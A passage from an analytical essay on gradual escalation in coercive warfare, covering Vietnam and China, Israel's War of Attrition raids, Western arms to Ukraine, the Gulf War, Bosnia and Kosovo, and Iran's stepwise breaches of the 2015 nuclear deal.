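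Walton thinks that an American occupation of Hanoi, Haiphong and the surrounding delta in 1965 would probably have brought China in. He is more doubtful that a raid a few miles across the border, or an invasion in 1967, would have done so. An article on HistoryNet says that Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's leading general, wanted to avoid provoking an American invasion. It says he expected to face one alone, because Hanoi would not put its forces under Chinese control. In that case Hanoi might never have made the request for help that Cohen treated as a condition. But Hanoi had sought the promises of June 1965, and a government about to lose its capital might have accepted terms it disliked in peacetime.

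Nearly all this evidence concerns an invasion. The Joint Chiefs' faster bombing plan fits the first level of escalation Zhou described, at which China would send arms and perhaps volunteers, and China did much of that in response to the slow campaign anyway. According to figures that Mazarr and colleagues reproduce, its deliveries of guns to North Vietnam rose from 80,500 in 1964 to 220,767 in 1965, and of artillery pieces from 1,205 to 4,439. The decisions not to invade the North or attack China probably did more to keep China out than the slow pace of the bombing, and a government can keep such limits on where it fights while moving quickly within them.

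The best defence of the slow start is that Washington did not yet know where those limits were. Zhou set out his ladder in private, more than three weeks after the first Rolling Thunder raid, and Cohen finished his study in June. A commander who bombed Phuc Yen and the border region in the first week would have been guessing at the limits. Small steps gave both governments time to exchange warnings and watch each other's actions. But Washington had learned most of what it would learn by the summer, so this argument justifies the slow pace that spring better than it justifies keeping that pace for three years.

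China did not enter the war when Johnson allowed strikes near its border in August 1967, or when Nixon mined Haiphong in 1972. Neither case is a good guide to how China would have reacted in 1965, because the Cultural Revolution had weakened it by 1967 and Beijing wanted better relations with Washington by 1972.

China's motives fit neither of Jervis's models neatly. Mao feared an American attack enough to begin moving industry inland in 1964 at enormous cost, though the Americans had no wish to invade China. A mistaken fear of this kind can start a spiral. But Mazarr and colleagues also find that a limited war suited Mao because it helped him against rivals at home, made China look more committed to revolution than the Soviet Union, and tied the Americans down in a war he expected them to lose. In January 1966 a North Vietnamese diplomat said that Hanoi was open to talks but could not enter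 them without united communist support, and Beijing refused to give it. American restraint helped keep China out of the fighting in the South, but it also left Beijing comfortable enough to block a settlement.

### Israel's deep raids on Egypt

A great power did intervene in the War of Attrition, which Israel and Egypt fought along the Suez Canal from March 1969 to August 1970. Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula in 1967, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to inflict more losses than Israel would accept to keep it. He relied on artillery, in which Egypt was stronger. Israel wanted to keep its gains without starting another general war or giving the Soviet Union, Egypt's main arms supplier, a reason to intervene, so at first it kept its air force out of the fighting.

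Huggins describes an Israeli air campaign that began on 20 July 1969 with the bombing of air defences, guns and commando bases near the canal. The Israelis stopped after nine days so that their government could judge the reaction. In August they struck only artillery, and only after heavy Egyptian shelling. From September to December they bombed Egyptian positions all along the canal and badly damaged the air defences there. Egypt did not agree to a ceasefire, but the Soviets did not send combat forces.

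At the end of December the Israeli cabinet decided to bomb deep inside Egypt, which new American F-4 Phantoms had made possible. The military aims ministers agreed on were to reduce the pressure on the canal, deter a full-scale war and force Egypt to accept a ceasefire. Some also hoped to break Egyptian morale or bring down Nasser. The raids began on 7 January 1970. Over the next four months Israeli aircraft flew 3,300 sorties and dropped more than 8,000 tons of bombs, with almost no losses.

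Nasser could not stop the raids, so on 22 January he flew to Moscow to ask for an air-defence system with Soviet crews. The Soviet leaders did not want to intervene, but refusing would have shown the world that Egypt mattered little to them. They sent missiles, crews and fighter pilots. On 18 April Israel called off a raid after discovering that Soviet pilots were about to intercept it, and the next day it ended the deep raids. The Soviets and Egyptians then moved their missiles up to the canal. Israel lost seven aircraft in the clashes of June and July, though its pilots shot down five Soviet-flown MiGs in a single fight. It accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire, which took effect on 7 August.

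Huggins classes the war as gradualism that failed. Other analysts see an escalation that went too far, and the dates support them. Israel bombed near the canal for more than five months without drawing in Soviet combat forces, but Nasser was in Moscow fifteen days after the first deep raid. Israel also stopped acting gradually when it began the deep raids, because they reached far beyond the front and some of the ministers behind them wanted to remove the Egyptian government.

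The earlier steps still contributed to the mistake. As Huggins points out, Israel took the mild reaction to its first strikes as permission to go further, and ministers gave little serious thought to Soviet intervention. Small steps had helped Washington find China's limits, partly because the Chinese spelled them out. Israel learned only that Moscow would tolerate bombing along the canal, and could infer very little from that about how Moscow would react to bombing around Cairo.

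Israel and Egypt behaved much as the spiral model predicts. Each attacked something the other valued, considered its own attacks restrained, and saw the other's as a provocation that called for further attacks. Israel hoped Egypt would notice how long it had kept its air force out of the fighting, and later how close to the canal it was bombing, but neither signal worked.

At first, the deep raids reduced Israeli casualties along the canal and made Egypt less able to attack across it. Without Soviet help, Nasser might have had to accept a ceasefire on Israel's terms. American analysts had expected China to step in before Hanoi gave way, and Israel's experience likewise suggests that a patron is most likely to intervene when its client is losing.

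### Arming Ukraine in stages

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments escalated mainly through the weapons they supplied. The United States sent HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, after Ukraine had promised not to fire them into Russia. Western tanks followed in early 2023, British Storm Shadow cruise missiles that May, American ATACMS missiles that autumn and F-16 fighters in the summer of 2024. In November 2024 President Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS at targets well inside Russia. The weapons were meant to convince Moscow that its invasion would fail, which is a strategy of denial, and the small steps were meant to avoid a war between Russia and NATO.

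Russia adapted between steps, as critics complained. Once the rocket launchers arrived, Russian forces moved ammunition dumps farther from the front and learned to jam the satellite guidance of Western shells and rockets. During the winter before Ukraine's 2023 offensive, they laid deep minefields and dug trenches across the south. By the time Biden relaxed the rules on ATACMS, Russia had moved many of its bombers out of range. North Vietnam had adapted in much the same way when it dispersed its fuel in barrels. But some delays happened because Ukrainian crews needed training and some weapons were scarce, not because of fear of escalation.

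Defenders answer that none of these steps led to a war between Russia and NATO. They get some support from a framework that Mazarr and colleagues built to assess the risk of American actions, based on research completed in July 2023. One of its fifteen questions is whether an action goes well beyond a proportional exchange of responses, and each delivery was a modest change from the one before. The questions about whether an action threatens the rival's leadership, command posts or nuclear forces are less favourable to small steps, because a long series of them can end with weapons that threaten those targets. The framework does not predict what a rival will do, and Mazarr and colleagues warn that nobody can reduce the risk of escalation to a single number.

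The most dangerous period of the war may have had little to do with any particular weapons delivery. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. At the time, Russian troops were retreating near Kharkiv and under heavy pressure at Kherson. If the risk came from the prospect of defeat, supplying the same weapons more slowly would have reduced it mainly by making Ukraine less successful on the battlefield.

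When Biden relaxed the rules on Ukraine's use of American missiles in November 2024, Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack NATO. Two explanations fit this response. Critics conclude that Russia had been bluffing and that Ukraine should have had the American missiles two years earlier. Defenders reply that Russia tolerated them because it had spent two years getting used to Western weapons.

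### What the absence of a war can prove

Defenders of gradualism cannot show that small steps prevented a wider war just by pointing out that none came. Suppose that small steps cut the chance of a wider war from 10 percent to 2 percent. A government that takes small steps will then avoid the war 98 times in 100. It will avoid the war just as often if the chance was 2 percent at any pace. Studying more governments that took small steps and avoided war therefore cannot show whether the small steps reduced the risk.

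Critics have a milder version of the same problem. Even if abandoning small steps raises the risk of a wider war to 10 percent, no war will follow nine times in ten, so one uneventful escalation proves little. Ten would be more persuasive, since the chance of getting through all ten without a wider war is about 35 percent if each carries a 10 percent risk and 82 percent if each carries a 2 percent risk. But there are rarely ten comparable cases, and governments tend to take large steps when they already believe the danger has passed, as Nixon did in 1972.

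Records of the other side's plans are better evidence. Zhou's conversations show that China cared a great deal about where the Americans fought, but contain little about how fast the bombing grew. Historians do not yet have comparable records of how Russia's leaders weighed each Western delivery.

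## Iraq in 1991, Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999

Many American officers came home from Vietnam convinced that gradual escalation had lost them the war. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, turned that belief into guidance for future wars. The United States then fought a war against Iraq in 1991 that seemed to support his view and one over Kosovo in 1999 that seemed to contradict it.

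### The Weinberger tests

Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, a speech to journalists in Washington, proposed six tests for deciding whether to send troops into combat abroad:

1. The fight is vital to the interests of the United States or its allies.
2. The country commits its forces wholeheartedly and means to win. Otherwise it stays out.
3. It has clear political and military objectives and knows how its forces can achieve them.
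4. It keeps checking that the size and make-up of its forces still fit the objectives.
5. It can reasonably expect the public and Congress to support the war.
6. It has no better option left than force.

Weinberger hoped the tests would prevent a "gradualist incremental approach, which almost always means the use of insufficient force". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine*, he was echoing Reagan, who had promised never again to ask young men to die in a war their government was "afraid to let them win".

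Much of Weinberger's speech concerns a different kind of gradualism from the one Schelling described. Weinberger feared that the country would drift into a war, and promised that Reagan would not let American forces "creep" into combat in Central America. He did not object to a small force if it was large enough for the job. He suggested that small combat forces might have prevented the Second World War by acting when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, and thought that a prompt, strong reaction to an apparently small event could avoid a much bigger one later.

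That advice is hard to combine with his first test. A rival's early breaches rarely seem to threaten anyone's vital interests, so a government that applied the tests strictly would often leave them unanswered. Almost nothing in the tests concerns pace, either. Still, Huggins writes that Weinberger took the military's lesson from Vietnam, that force should not escalate gradually, and made it a tenet of his doctrine.

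### Instant Thunder and the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within days Colonel John Warden and a small Air Force planning staff in the Pentagon had drafted an air campaign against Iraq. They called it Instant Thunder to contrast it with Rolling Thunder. Warden wanted to strike 84 targets in about a week, including command posts, communications, power stations and air defences, so that Saddam Hussein's government could no longer direct the country. The plan relied on paralysing Iraq's leaders and depended little on their fear of further escalation, so in that respect it was closer to brute force than to coercion.

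Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the coalition's air forces in the Gulf, thought Warden had neglected the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Horner's planners kept many of Warden's targets and added a long attack on Iraqi troops. Most of the senior airmen had flown in Vietnam, and they insisted on starting with massive force.

Coalition aircraft began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 and cut off Baghdad's electricity on the first night, but Iraq did not give in. Venable and Lukasik (2021) point out in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* that most of the targets were connected with control of the air early in the war, and later with the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait. Hosmer (2001) finds in *The Conflict over Kosovo*, a RAND study for the Air Force, that the bombing's main contribution was to make those troops desert or lose the will to fight.

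The air campaign did have some coercive effect before the ground attack. On 15 February Iraq offered to discuss leaving Kuwait, with many conditions. A week later it accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over three weeks. President George H. W. Bush wanted the Iraqis out within a week and gave them until noon on 23 February to start. They did not, and the ground attack began the next day.

Pape counts Iraq as a success for coercion, because Saddam agreed to the main demand once he saw that his army could not hold Kuwait. George and Simons count it as a failure, because he had let the January deadline pass. The two verdicts are compatible, since the ultimatum failed but five weeks of bombing then produced an offer, which Bush thought inadequate. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have honored it.

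American airmen saw the 1991 Gulf War as a vindication of speed and mass. They were right about how to fight, but the war is weaker evidence about coercion. Heavy initial strikes on Baghdad did not produce a quick settlement, and when Saddam began to bargain, he was also facing a blockade and more than half a million coalition troops.

### Small strikes in Bosnia

When Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, Bosnian Serb forces backed by Serbian president Slobodan Milosevic besieged Sarajevo and drove Muslims from much of Bosnia. The United Nations sent lightly armed peacekeepers and declared several towns "safe areas".

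NATO became involved in Bosnia one step at a time. In October 1992 its aircraft began watching for banned military flights. In April 1993 it began Operation Deny Flight, under which they could shoot down violators. That summer the UN let NATO bomb in defence of peacekeepers and plan strikes to deter or punish attacks on them.

NATO seldom used these powers. Every strike needed approval from both NATO and the UN, which officers called the "dual key". Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, wanted the UN to look neutral and feared for the peacekeepers, and at first only he could give the UN's approval. By the time officers reached him, it was often too late to help a unit under attack. Figures that Huggins reproduces show that 63 aircraft dropped bombs between April 1994 and July 1995. Of these, 39 took part in one raid on an airfield, leaving 24 for all the other strikes.

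After NATO's first strikes, near Gorazde in April 1994, the Bosnian Serbs took 150 peacekeepers hostage. In May 1995 NATO twice bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital. The Bosnian Serbs took 370 more peacekeepers hostage and used them as human shields, and NATO stopped bombing. In July the Bosnian Serbs overran the safe area of Srebrenica. NATO responded by sending two aircraft to bomb their positions. The Bosnian Serbs killed more than 7,000 men and boys there, then took Zepa, another safe area.

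Bosnia is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that small steps can signal weak resolve. Huggins thinks the slow approvals taught the Bosnian Serbs that NATO was not serious. But the hostages also limited NATO. A heavier raid in 1994 would still have left the peacekeepers exposed to capture, so governments with troops in Bosnia had good reason to refuse one.

### Operation Deliberate Force

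After Srebrenica, the intervening governments agreed in London to launch large-scale air strikes if the Bosnian Serbs attacked Gorazde. NATO's council soon extended the threat to the other safe areas. It also decided in advance which events would start the bombing, so that commanders would not have to ask again. UN Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali delegated his authority to approve air strikes to General Bernard Janvier, the UN's military commander in the region. Britain withdrew its troops from Gorazde, and other peacekeepers moved to defensible positions, which left fewer peacekeepers for the Bosnian Serbs to take hostage.

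Lieutenant General Michael Ryan, the American commander of NATO's air forces in the region, had divided Bosnia into two overlapping zones and sorted the targets into three groups. The first group directly threatened a safe area, the second could threaten one indirectly, and the third was the Bosnian Serbs' wider infrastructure. NATO's council approved strikes on the first two groups in whichever zone the Bosnian Serbs had attacked, and let Ryan strike air defences anywhere.

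On 28 August 1995 a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 38 people, and on 30 August NATO began Operation Deliberate Force. After two days of bombing, the UN commander, General Janvier, ordered a pause for talks. *The Use of Pauses in Coercion* (Nemeth 2009) argues from theory that a pause gives the target time to reorganise and makes the coercer look restrained, and that both effects are worse when the coercer is a coalition. The Bosnian Serbs used the pause to stall and left their heavy weapons around Sarajevo. But NATO resumed bombing on 5 September with a wider set of targets, including bridges and supply depots, and on 14 September the Bosnian Serb leaders accepted its demands. NATO had flown 3,515 sorties, lost one aircraft and used 1,026 bombs and missiles, about 69 percent of them precision-guided.

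Huggins treats Deny Flight and Deliberate Force as a single gradual campaign that worked. That reading needs qualification, since more than two years of small steps failed and two weeks of heavier bombing succeeded. Huggins himself writes that air power worked once NATO used it as "a heavy, blunt instrument", so Bosnia supports the critics of gradualism at least as well as it supports him.

Deliberate Force also fell short of an all-out attack. Ryan started around Sarajevo, later expanded the bombing to the northwest, and never attacked the third group of targets. On 10 September NATO fired cruise missiles because the air defences in the northwest were dangerous for pilots. The Bosnian Serb leaders saw the missiles as a serious escalation, which NATO had not intended. Ryan hurried through his target list in case politicians stopped him. Richard Holbrooke, the American negotiator, worried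 that Ryan would run out of targets before there was a deal.

The Bosnian Serbs faced other pressures too. Milosevic wanted relief from UN sanctions, and in 1994 he had cut ties with the Bosnian Serbs and closed the border. Croatia had retaken most of the land held by its own Serb rebels. On 8 September Bosnian government and Croatian troops launched an offensive in western Bosnia, and NATO's strikes on communications then made it difficult for Bosnian Serb commanders to coordinate their defence. The Bosnian Serbs were losing ground while NATO was bombing them, which fits Pape's argument about denial and makes it hard to say how much the bombing achieved by itself.

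### The short war that NATO expected

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. In 1998 Yugoslav forces fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian insurgent movement, began terrorising civilians. Milosevic, by then president of Yugoslavia, accepted some limits on his forces that October under threat of NATO air strikes. Early in 1999 he refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement, which would have sharply cut the Serb military and police presence in Kosovo and brought in a NATO-led force. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

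GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a campaign that NATO expected to last two days. The allies had approved about 50 targets, mostly air defences, and none in central Belgrade. They thought a few days of bombing would be enough because of Deliberate Force and the threats of 1998. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, recalled that his superiors told him he would bomb for "two, maybe three nights". He prepared to hit about 90 targets.

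The success of the 1998 threat may have misled the allies. Gurantz's *Does punishment work?* (2022) argues that famous bombing campaigns are a biased sample because punishment was already likely to fail in those cases. A leader who will yield to the threat of bombing usually does so before the bombs fall, but Milosevic had already refused by March 1999.

Milošević expected a short campaign as well. According to Hosmer, Milošević's intelligence sources and NATO's recent behaviour encouraged him to think that any strikes would be limited. He also believed that signing the Rambouillet agreement might cost him power, because he had built his career on Serb control of Kosovo. If the bombing did last, he counted on Russian support, NATO aircrew losses and Serb civilian deaths to force the allies into a better offer.

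NATO had divided its plan into three phases. The first covered air defences and command posts throughout Yugoslavia, the second military targets in Kosovo and southern Serbia, and the third military and security targets across the country, including Belgrade. The allies moved to the second phase within days. They never formally approved the third but cleared many of its targets one by one. Missiles hit interior ministry buildings in central Belgrade in early April, and in May NATO attacked the power grid.

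GAO found that reviews by higher commands and governments often added two weeks to target approvals. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 needed higher approval, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. For about a month, the commanders had no statement of the conditions for success. NATO also publicly ruled out a ground attack, so Yugoslav troops could scatter and hide without preparing for one.

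### General Short's objections

Short said he would have "gone for the head of the snake on the first night" by cutting off Belgrade's electricity, destroying its Danube bridges and hitting five or six headquarters in the city. He thought Milosevic's circle would then have started asking what the following nights would be like, and that he could have won in three or four weeks. Other senior American officials told GAO that the gradual approach had made the war two or three times as long as necessary. They thought it had given Yugoslav forces time to adjust and might have led Milosevic to underestimate NATO's determination.

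These two charges are familiar from other critics of gradual escalation, and the people making them here knew the operation well. But they were estimating how Milosevic would have reacted to a campaign that never took place, and some of the evidence goes against them. The Serbs dispersed their ground forces before the bombing began, so a faster start would not have caught them massed. Milosevic had also formed his view of NATO's resolve before the first strike, so the cautious opening weeks cannot have created that view, though they probably confirmed it.

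Hosmer accepts that an early attack on Belgrade could have shortened the war, but doubts it would have shortened it as much as Short believed. Russia needed time to abandon Milosevic, and Milosevic needed time to see that the refugees and civilian deaths would not split NATO. Weeks of air-raid alarms also helped to wear down the Serbian public. An early attack might even have left Serb leaders with little more to lose, and so "killed the hostage", as American officials had feared doing in Vietnam. In the Gulf War, an attack on Baghdad's power supply on the first night did not bring an early settlement.

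By Weinberger's tests, the United States should not have fought the Kosovo war, or at least not in this way. Few Americans considered Kosovo a vital interest, the objectives were vague, and NATO held back much of its force. Support at home was also doubtful. The Senate authorised the air campaign by 58 votes to 41, but a month into the bombing the same resolution failed in the House of Representatives on a 213–213 tie.

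### The refugees

NATO had gone to war to stop the violence in Kosovo, but Venable and Lukasik note that ethnic cleansing sped up once the bombing began. Yugoslav forces pushed some 700,000 people into Albania and Macedonia. Hosmer writes that Milosevic hoped to permanently change the province's ethnic makeup and to make the bombing look counterproductive. At first, NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, where they could do little to stop small units from emptying villages.

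William Cohen, the defense secretary, and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later called the Kosovo campaign the most effective air operation in history. Cohen and Shelton (2000) listed the rescue of more than a million refugees as one of its achievements. The refugees did go home, but many had been displaced only after the bombing started.

A faster campaign might have spared some of those expelled, but it would have had to be very fast, because most of those who fled had left by the end of April. Even if Short had won in the three to four weeks he predicted, much of the expulsion would already have happened. To prevent it, NATO would have needed troops on the ground or an agreement before the war. The expulsions also hurt Milosevic, because they hardened NATO's terms and made the allied governments more willing to keep bombing.

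### Why Milosevic gave in

On 2 June Martti Ahtisaari, the president of Finland, and Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's envoy, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milosevic accepted them the next day, and the bombing ended on 10 June, after 78 days. Hosmer studied why Milosevic settled then. Hosmer had no Yugoslav government records, so he relied on statements by Milosevic, his associates and foreign negotiators, and on what they could see at the time.

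The growing damage clearly mattered. Estimated repair costs ran to tens of billions of dollars, NATO was destroying factories that belonged to Milosevic's friends, and the workers who had traditionally supported him were losing their jobs. After about a month, public defiance began to give way to weariness, and by June Milosevic could make concessions that might have brought him down in March. Attacks on the army seem to have mattered much less, since most of its tanks, artillery and troops survived. This is a problem for Pape's theory, because NATO had not shown that Yugoslavia's military plan would fail.

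Hosmer thinks fear of worse bombing was decisive. Milosevic and his colleagues took the terms of 2 June as an ultimatum and expected NATO to destroy the country's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories if they refused. They could see the attacks growing and NATO bringing in more aircraft. They also believed, wrongly, that NATO was already bombing civilians on purpose. Meanwhile, allied commanders were complaining about their restrictions. After NATO hit the Chinese embassy by mistake on 7 May, they could not attack new targets within five miles of the centre of Belgrade.

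If Hosmer is right, Kosovo is good evidence for Schelling's premise that a target yields to avoid future harm. It also counts against the claim that slow steps always make a coercer look weak, because weeks of escalation had made further escalation believable, even to people who had at first expected NATO to stop. Still, a leader who has just surrendered has an obvious motive to say he did it to save his people from slaughter.

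The threat of an invasion probably had less direct effect, and it may have influenced Moscow more than Belgrade. NATO had not agreed to invade and would have needed two or three months to assemble the troops. But the Russians told Milosevic that an invasion was coming, and Hosmer thinks their own belief in it helped persuade President Boris Yeltsin to accept NATO's main demands.

Russia's change of position best explains the timing, since Milosevic gave in one day after hearing terms that Russia supported. The change left him without a powerful friend and made the threat of heavier bombing more believable, because Moscow no longer seemed likely to object. Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* suggests instead that he accepted as part of a joint manoeuvre with Russia to keep the northeast of Kosovo for Serbia. Russian troops reached Pristina, the provincial capital, but Hungary, Bulgaria and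 Romania closed their airspace to reinforcements. On 18 June Russia agreed to spread its soldiers among the American, French and German zones. The troop movements are consistent with a secret plan, but Russia could also have sent the troops on its own initiative to gain influence after the war.

The terms had changed since Rambouillet. NATO forces would have access only to Kosovo, whereas the earlier text had let them move through all of Yugoslavia. The UN would run the civilian administration, and the suggestion of a referendum on Kosovo's future was gone. Dropping the referendum was a real concession, because Serbs had expected to lose the province through it. The change on access mattered less, since Serb leaders had not given it as a reason for refusing in March. In other ways the new terms were harsher, especially the requirement that all Serb forces leave. The terms let Milosevic claim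 a victory, but he would hardly have accepted them without the bombing.

These causes worked together, and no one can separate their effects by studying a single case. Milosevic most likely gave in because he feared heavier bombing and stopped hoping for a better offer when Russia changed sides.

### Huggins's conditions

Huggins used Rolling Thunder, the War of Attrition and Bosnia to derive conditions for a successful gradual air campaign. Kosovo prompted his study but was not one of his cases, so it offers a fair test of those conditions. He warned that three cases were too few for firm prescriptions and meant the conditions only as ways to improve the odds of success.

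| Huggins's condition | Kosovo, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Isolate the adversary from its patrons | Absent until early June, when Russia backed NATO's terms |
| Know what the adversary values, how it decides and how it will react | Poor: the allies expected Milosevic to yield in days |
| Do not rely on bombing to send subtle messages | Mixed: the first strikes were largely a show of resolve, and Belgrade later saw a bigger threat than NATO intended |
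| Control the air | Partial: air defences survived, but could not protect fixed targets |
| Coordinate diplomacy with force (helpful, not essential) | Present by June, when NATO stepped up its strikes as talks on the withdrawal stalled |
| Set political limits, then let commanders run the campaign | Absent: governments reviewed individual targets |

NATO won in Kosovo although it met few of these conditions, so most of them cannot be necessary. The case for isolation is strongest, because Milosevic settled almost as soon as he lost Russia's support. Huggins has good reason to think that isolation matters especially in a gradual campaign. Slow escalation gives a patron time to replace what the bombing destroys, as China and the Soviet Union did for North Vietnam. The other conditions would help a fast campaign about as much as a slow one.

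Huggins takes his last condition from Deliberate Force, in which NATO's council approved the plan in advance and then let Ryan run it. Ryan controlled the details as closely as Johnson had, even choosing the points where bombs would land, but he was an airman in the theater. He and his closest staff worked 18-hour days. Huggins doubts that one commander could run a bigger or longer war this way, and the war in Kosovo was both bigger and longer.

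### What an alliance will permit

In March 1999 NATO had nineteen members and acted by consensus, so it could not choose a fast campaign over a slow one. Stockton writes in *Seeking Middle Ground* (2001) that such coalitions tend to settle on a "lowest common denominator" strategy, which is often gradual escalation. Some senior American officials told GAO that the campaign might never have begun if certain allies had known it would take almost three months. Hosmer concludes that a heavy attack on Belgrade at the start was never politically possible, and Short himself acknowledged the political limits.

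The restrictions also helped to keep the alliance together. Germany's government depended on the Greens, a formerly pacifist party. At a stormy congress on 13 May, the Greens rejected a motion for an immediate end to the bombing and voted 444 to 318 for a "limited halt" instead. Passing the motion would probably have brought the government down, and more civilian deaths might have changed the result. NATO did not pause the bombing, though several allied governments had proposed a pause.

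NATO started slowly because of alliance politics, which is not evidence that a slow start works better. The best argument for gradualism in Kosovo is that it brought the allies to a level of force they would have refused at the outset. By May they were approving attacks on power supplies, because lesser attacks had failed and NATO could not easily stop without a result. If NATO had insisted on deciding everything in March, it would probably have agreed to only a few nights of bombing, or none.

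The disadvantage is that the target can see these divisions too. The Bosnian Serbs took hostages from the countries most reluctant to bomb, and the tactic worked until those countries moved their troops. Milosevic tried to split the alliance with refugees and pictures of dead civilians, and he had a reason to hold out as long as he thought he might succeed.

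## Iran's step-by-step breaches of nuclear limits, 2019–2025

In Kosovo, NATO raised the pressure slowly because its members could not agree to move faster. In the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, the target also moved gradually. From 2019, Iran exceeded the limits of a 2015 agreement in small steps, and at each step the other parties had to decide whether this was the breach to punish.

### Salami tactics and small faits accomplis

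Creeping violations, or salami tactics, break a limit in steps that each seem too small to deserve a strong response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off larger and larger parts of their own party.

Schelling thought a child must have invented the tactic of breaking a rule in small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and dips his feet. When nobody stops him, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water, and then he starts to wade. To stop him at any step, his parents would have to make a scene over an inch or two of water.

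Governments have the same difficulty because their commitments are unclear about minor violations. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers stray across its border. A rival can therefore test a commitment with a small violation, call it a mistake if it meets resistance, and go further if it does not.

Maass treats salami tactics as a series of small faits accomplis, in which one side takes what it wants before the other can react. The other side must then accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. A defender who only had to deter must now compel, which is usually harder. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026), the political scientist Dan Altman finds in his book *Taking Territory* that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued. Governments now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war over it.

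An invented example shows how a defender can wait too long. Suppose a rival plans ten breaches, each of which would do the defender 5 units of harm. A strong response would prevent further breaches but not undo earlier ones, and would itself do the defender 30 units of harm. Responding at the outset would prevent 50 units of harm. But if the defender sees only an even chance that the rival will continue, it expects a response to prevent only about 25, which is less than the 30 it would suffer by responding, so it waits for more evidence. After four breaches it is sure the rival will continue, but the remaining six would do only 30 units of harm, so a response would bring no net benefit.

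In the example, every breach is equally harmful. In a nuclear programme, the last step, a bomb, matters more than all the earlier ones combined, so a government can let many early breaches pass and still have good reason to act near the end.

Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviets had used them in Cuba without realising how little more Washington would tolerate. He suggested that a defender who cannot define every threshold might gain from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", since a rival would then be warier of exploiting loopholes. That reputation might deter an opportunist, but it could easily alarm a rival who is already afraid and set off a spiral of escalation.

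### The limits and the breaches

Iran agreed to the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it would keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas (202.8 kg of uranium) and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. Brewer and Nephew (2019), in *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, explain that under these limits Iran would have needed a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also gained access to every stage of uranium production.

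Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching to 3.67 percent leaves about 26 of them, 20 percent leaves four, and 60 percent leaves fewer than one. Weapons-grade uranium, at about 90 percent, has roughly one other atom for every nine of uranium-235. Most of the separation is therefore done at enrichment levels far below 90 percent.

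President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. From 8 May 2019 it stopped carrying out its commitments "on a step-by-step basis", according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025).

| When | Iran's step | What others did around that time |
|---|---|---|
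| July 2019 | Stock reaches 205.0 kg; enrichment rises to about 4.5% | European protests and more American sanctions |
| September 2019 to January 2020 | Drops limits on centrifuge research, enriches at the underground Fordow plant, then renounces all operating limits | Britain, France and Germany open the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, then extend its deadlines |
| January 2021 | Begins enriching to 20% at Fordow | European protests; the new Biden administration offers talks |
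| February 2021 | Stops the extra inspections it had accepted in the deal | The IAEA negotiates a temporary arrangement; the Europeans drop a planned censure |
| April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60% | Talks on reviving the deal continue in Vienna |
| June 2022 | Removes the deal's cameras and monitoring equipment | The IAEA's board censures Iran by 30 votes to 2 |
| November 2022 | Enriches to 60% at Fordow as well | The board had censured Iran days earlier, by 26 votes to 2 |
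| December 2024 | Raises output of 60% uranium at Fordow to over 34 kg a month | The board had censured Iran two weeks earlier, by 19 votes to 3 |
| June 2025 | Announces a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | The board finds Iran in breach of its inspection obligations; Israel and then the United States bomb its nuclear sites |
| July 2025 | Suspends cooperation with the IAEA | Britain, France and Germany start the process that restores UN sanctions in September |

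The first breach put Iran 2.2 kg, or about 1 percent, over the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile. Brewer and Nephew judged that the early steps did not merit a red line or the military response that might follow. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg, almost 49 times the limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, which by the IAEA's measure would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

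### Two remedies

Iran denied that these were breaches. In its statement of 8 May 2019, which the IAEA (2020) quotes, it claimed a right under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal to stop some of its measures. Paragraph 26 records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would entitle it to stop carrying out its commitments in whole or in part. Paragraph 36 lets any party do the same if the dispute procedure fails to settle a serious complaint. Iran treated "in part" as permission to move one step at a time. It gave the remaining parties sixty days to restore its oil sales and banking links. When they could not, it took another step and gave them another sixty days.

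Iran practised gradual compellence and came closer to Schelling's ideal than Johnson had in 1965. Its nuclear steps were visibly linked to its complaint about the nuclear deal. Each step came with a deadline, and Iran said it would reverse them all if it got the promised relief. It still failed to get the sanctions lifted. European governments could not make their banks and companies defy American sanctions, and the United States, which could have lifted them, added more.

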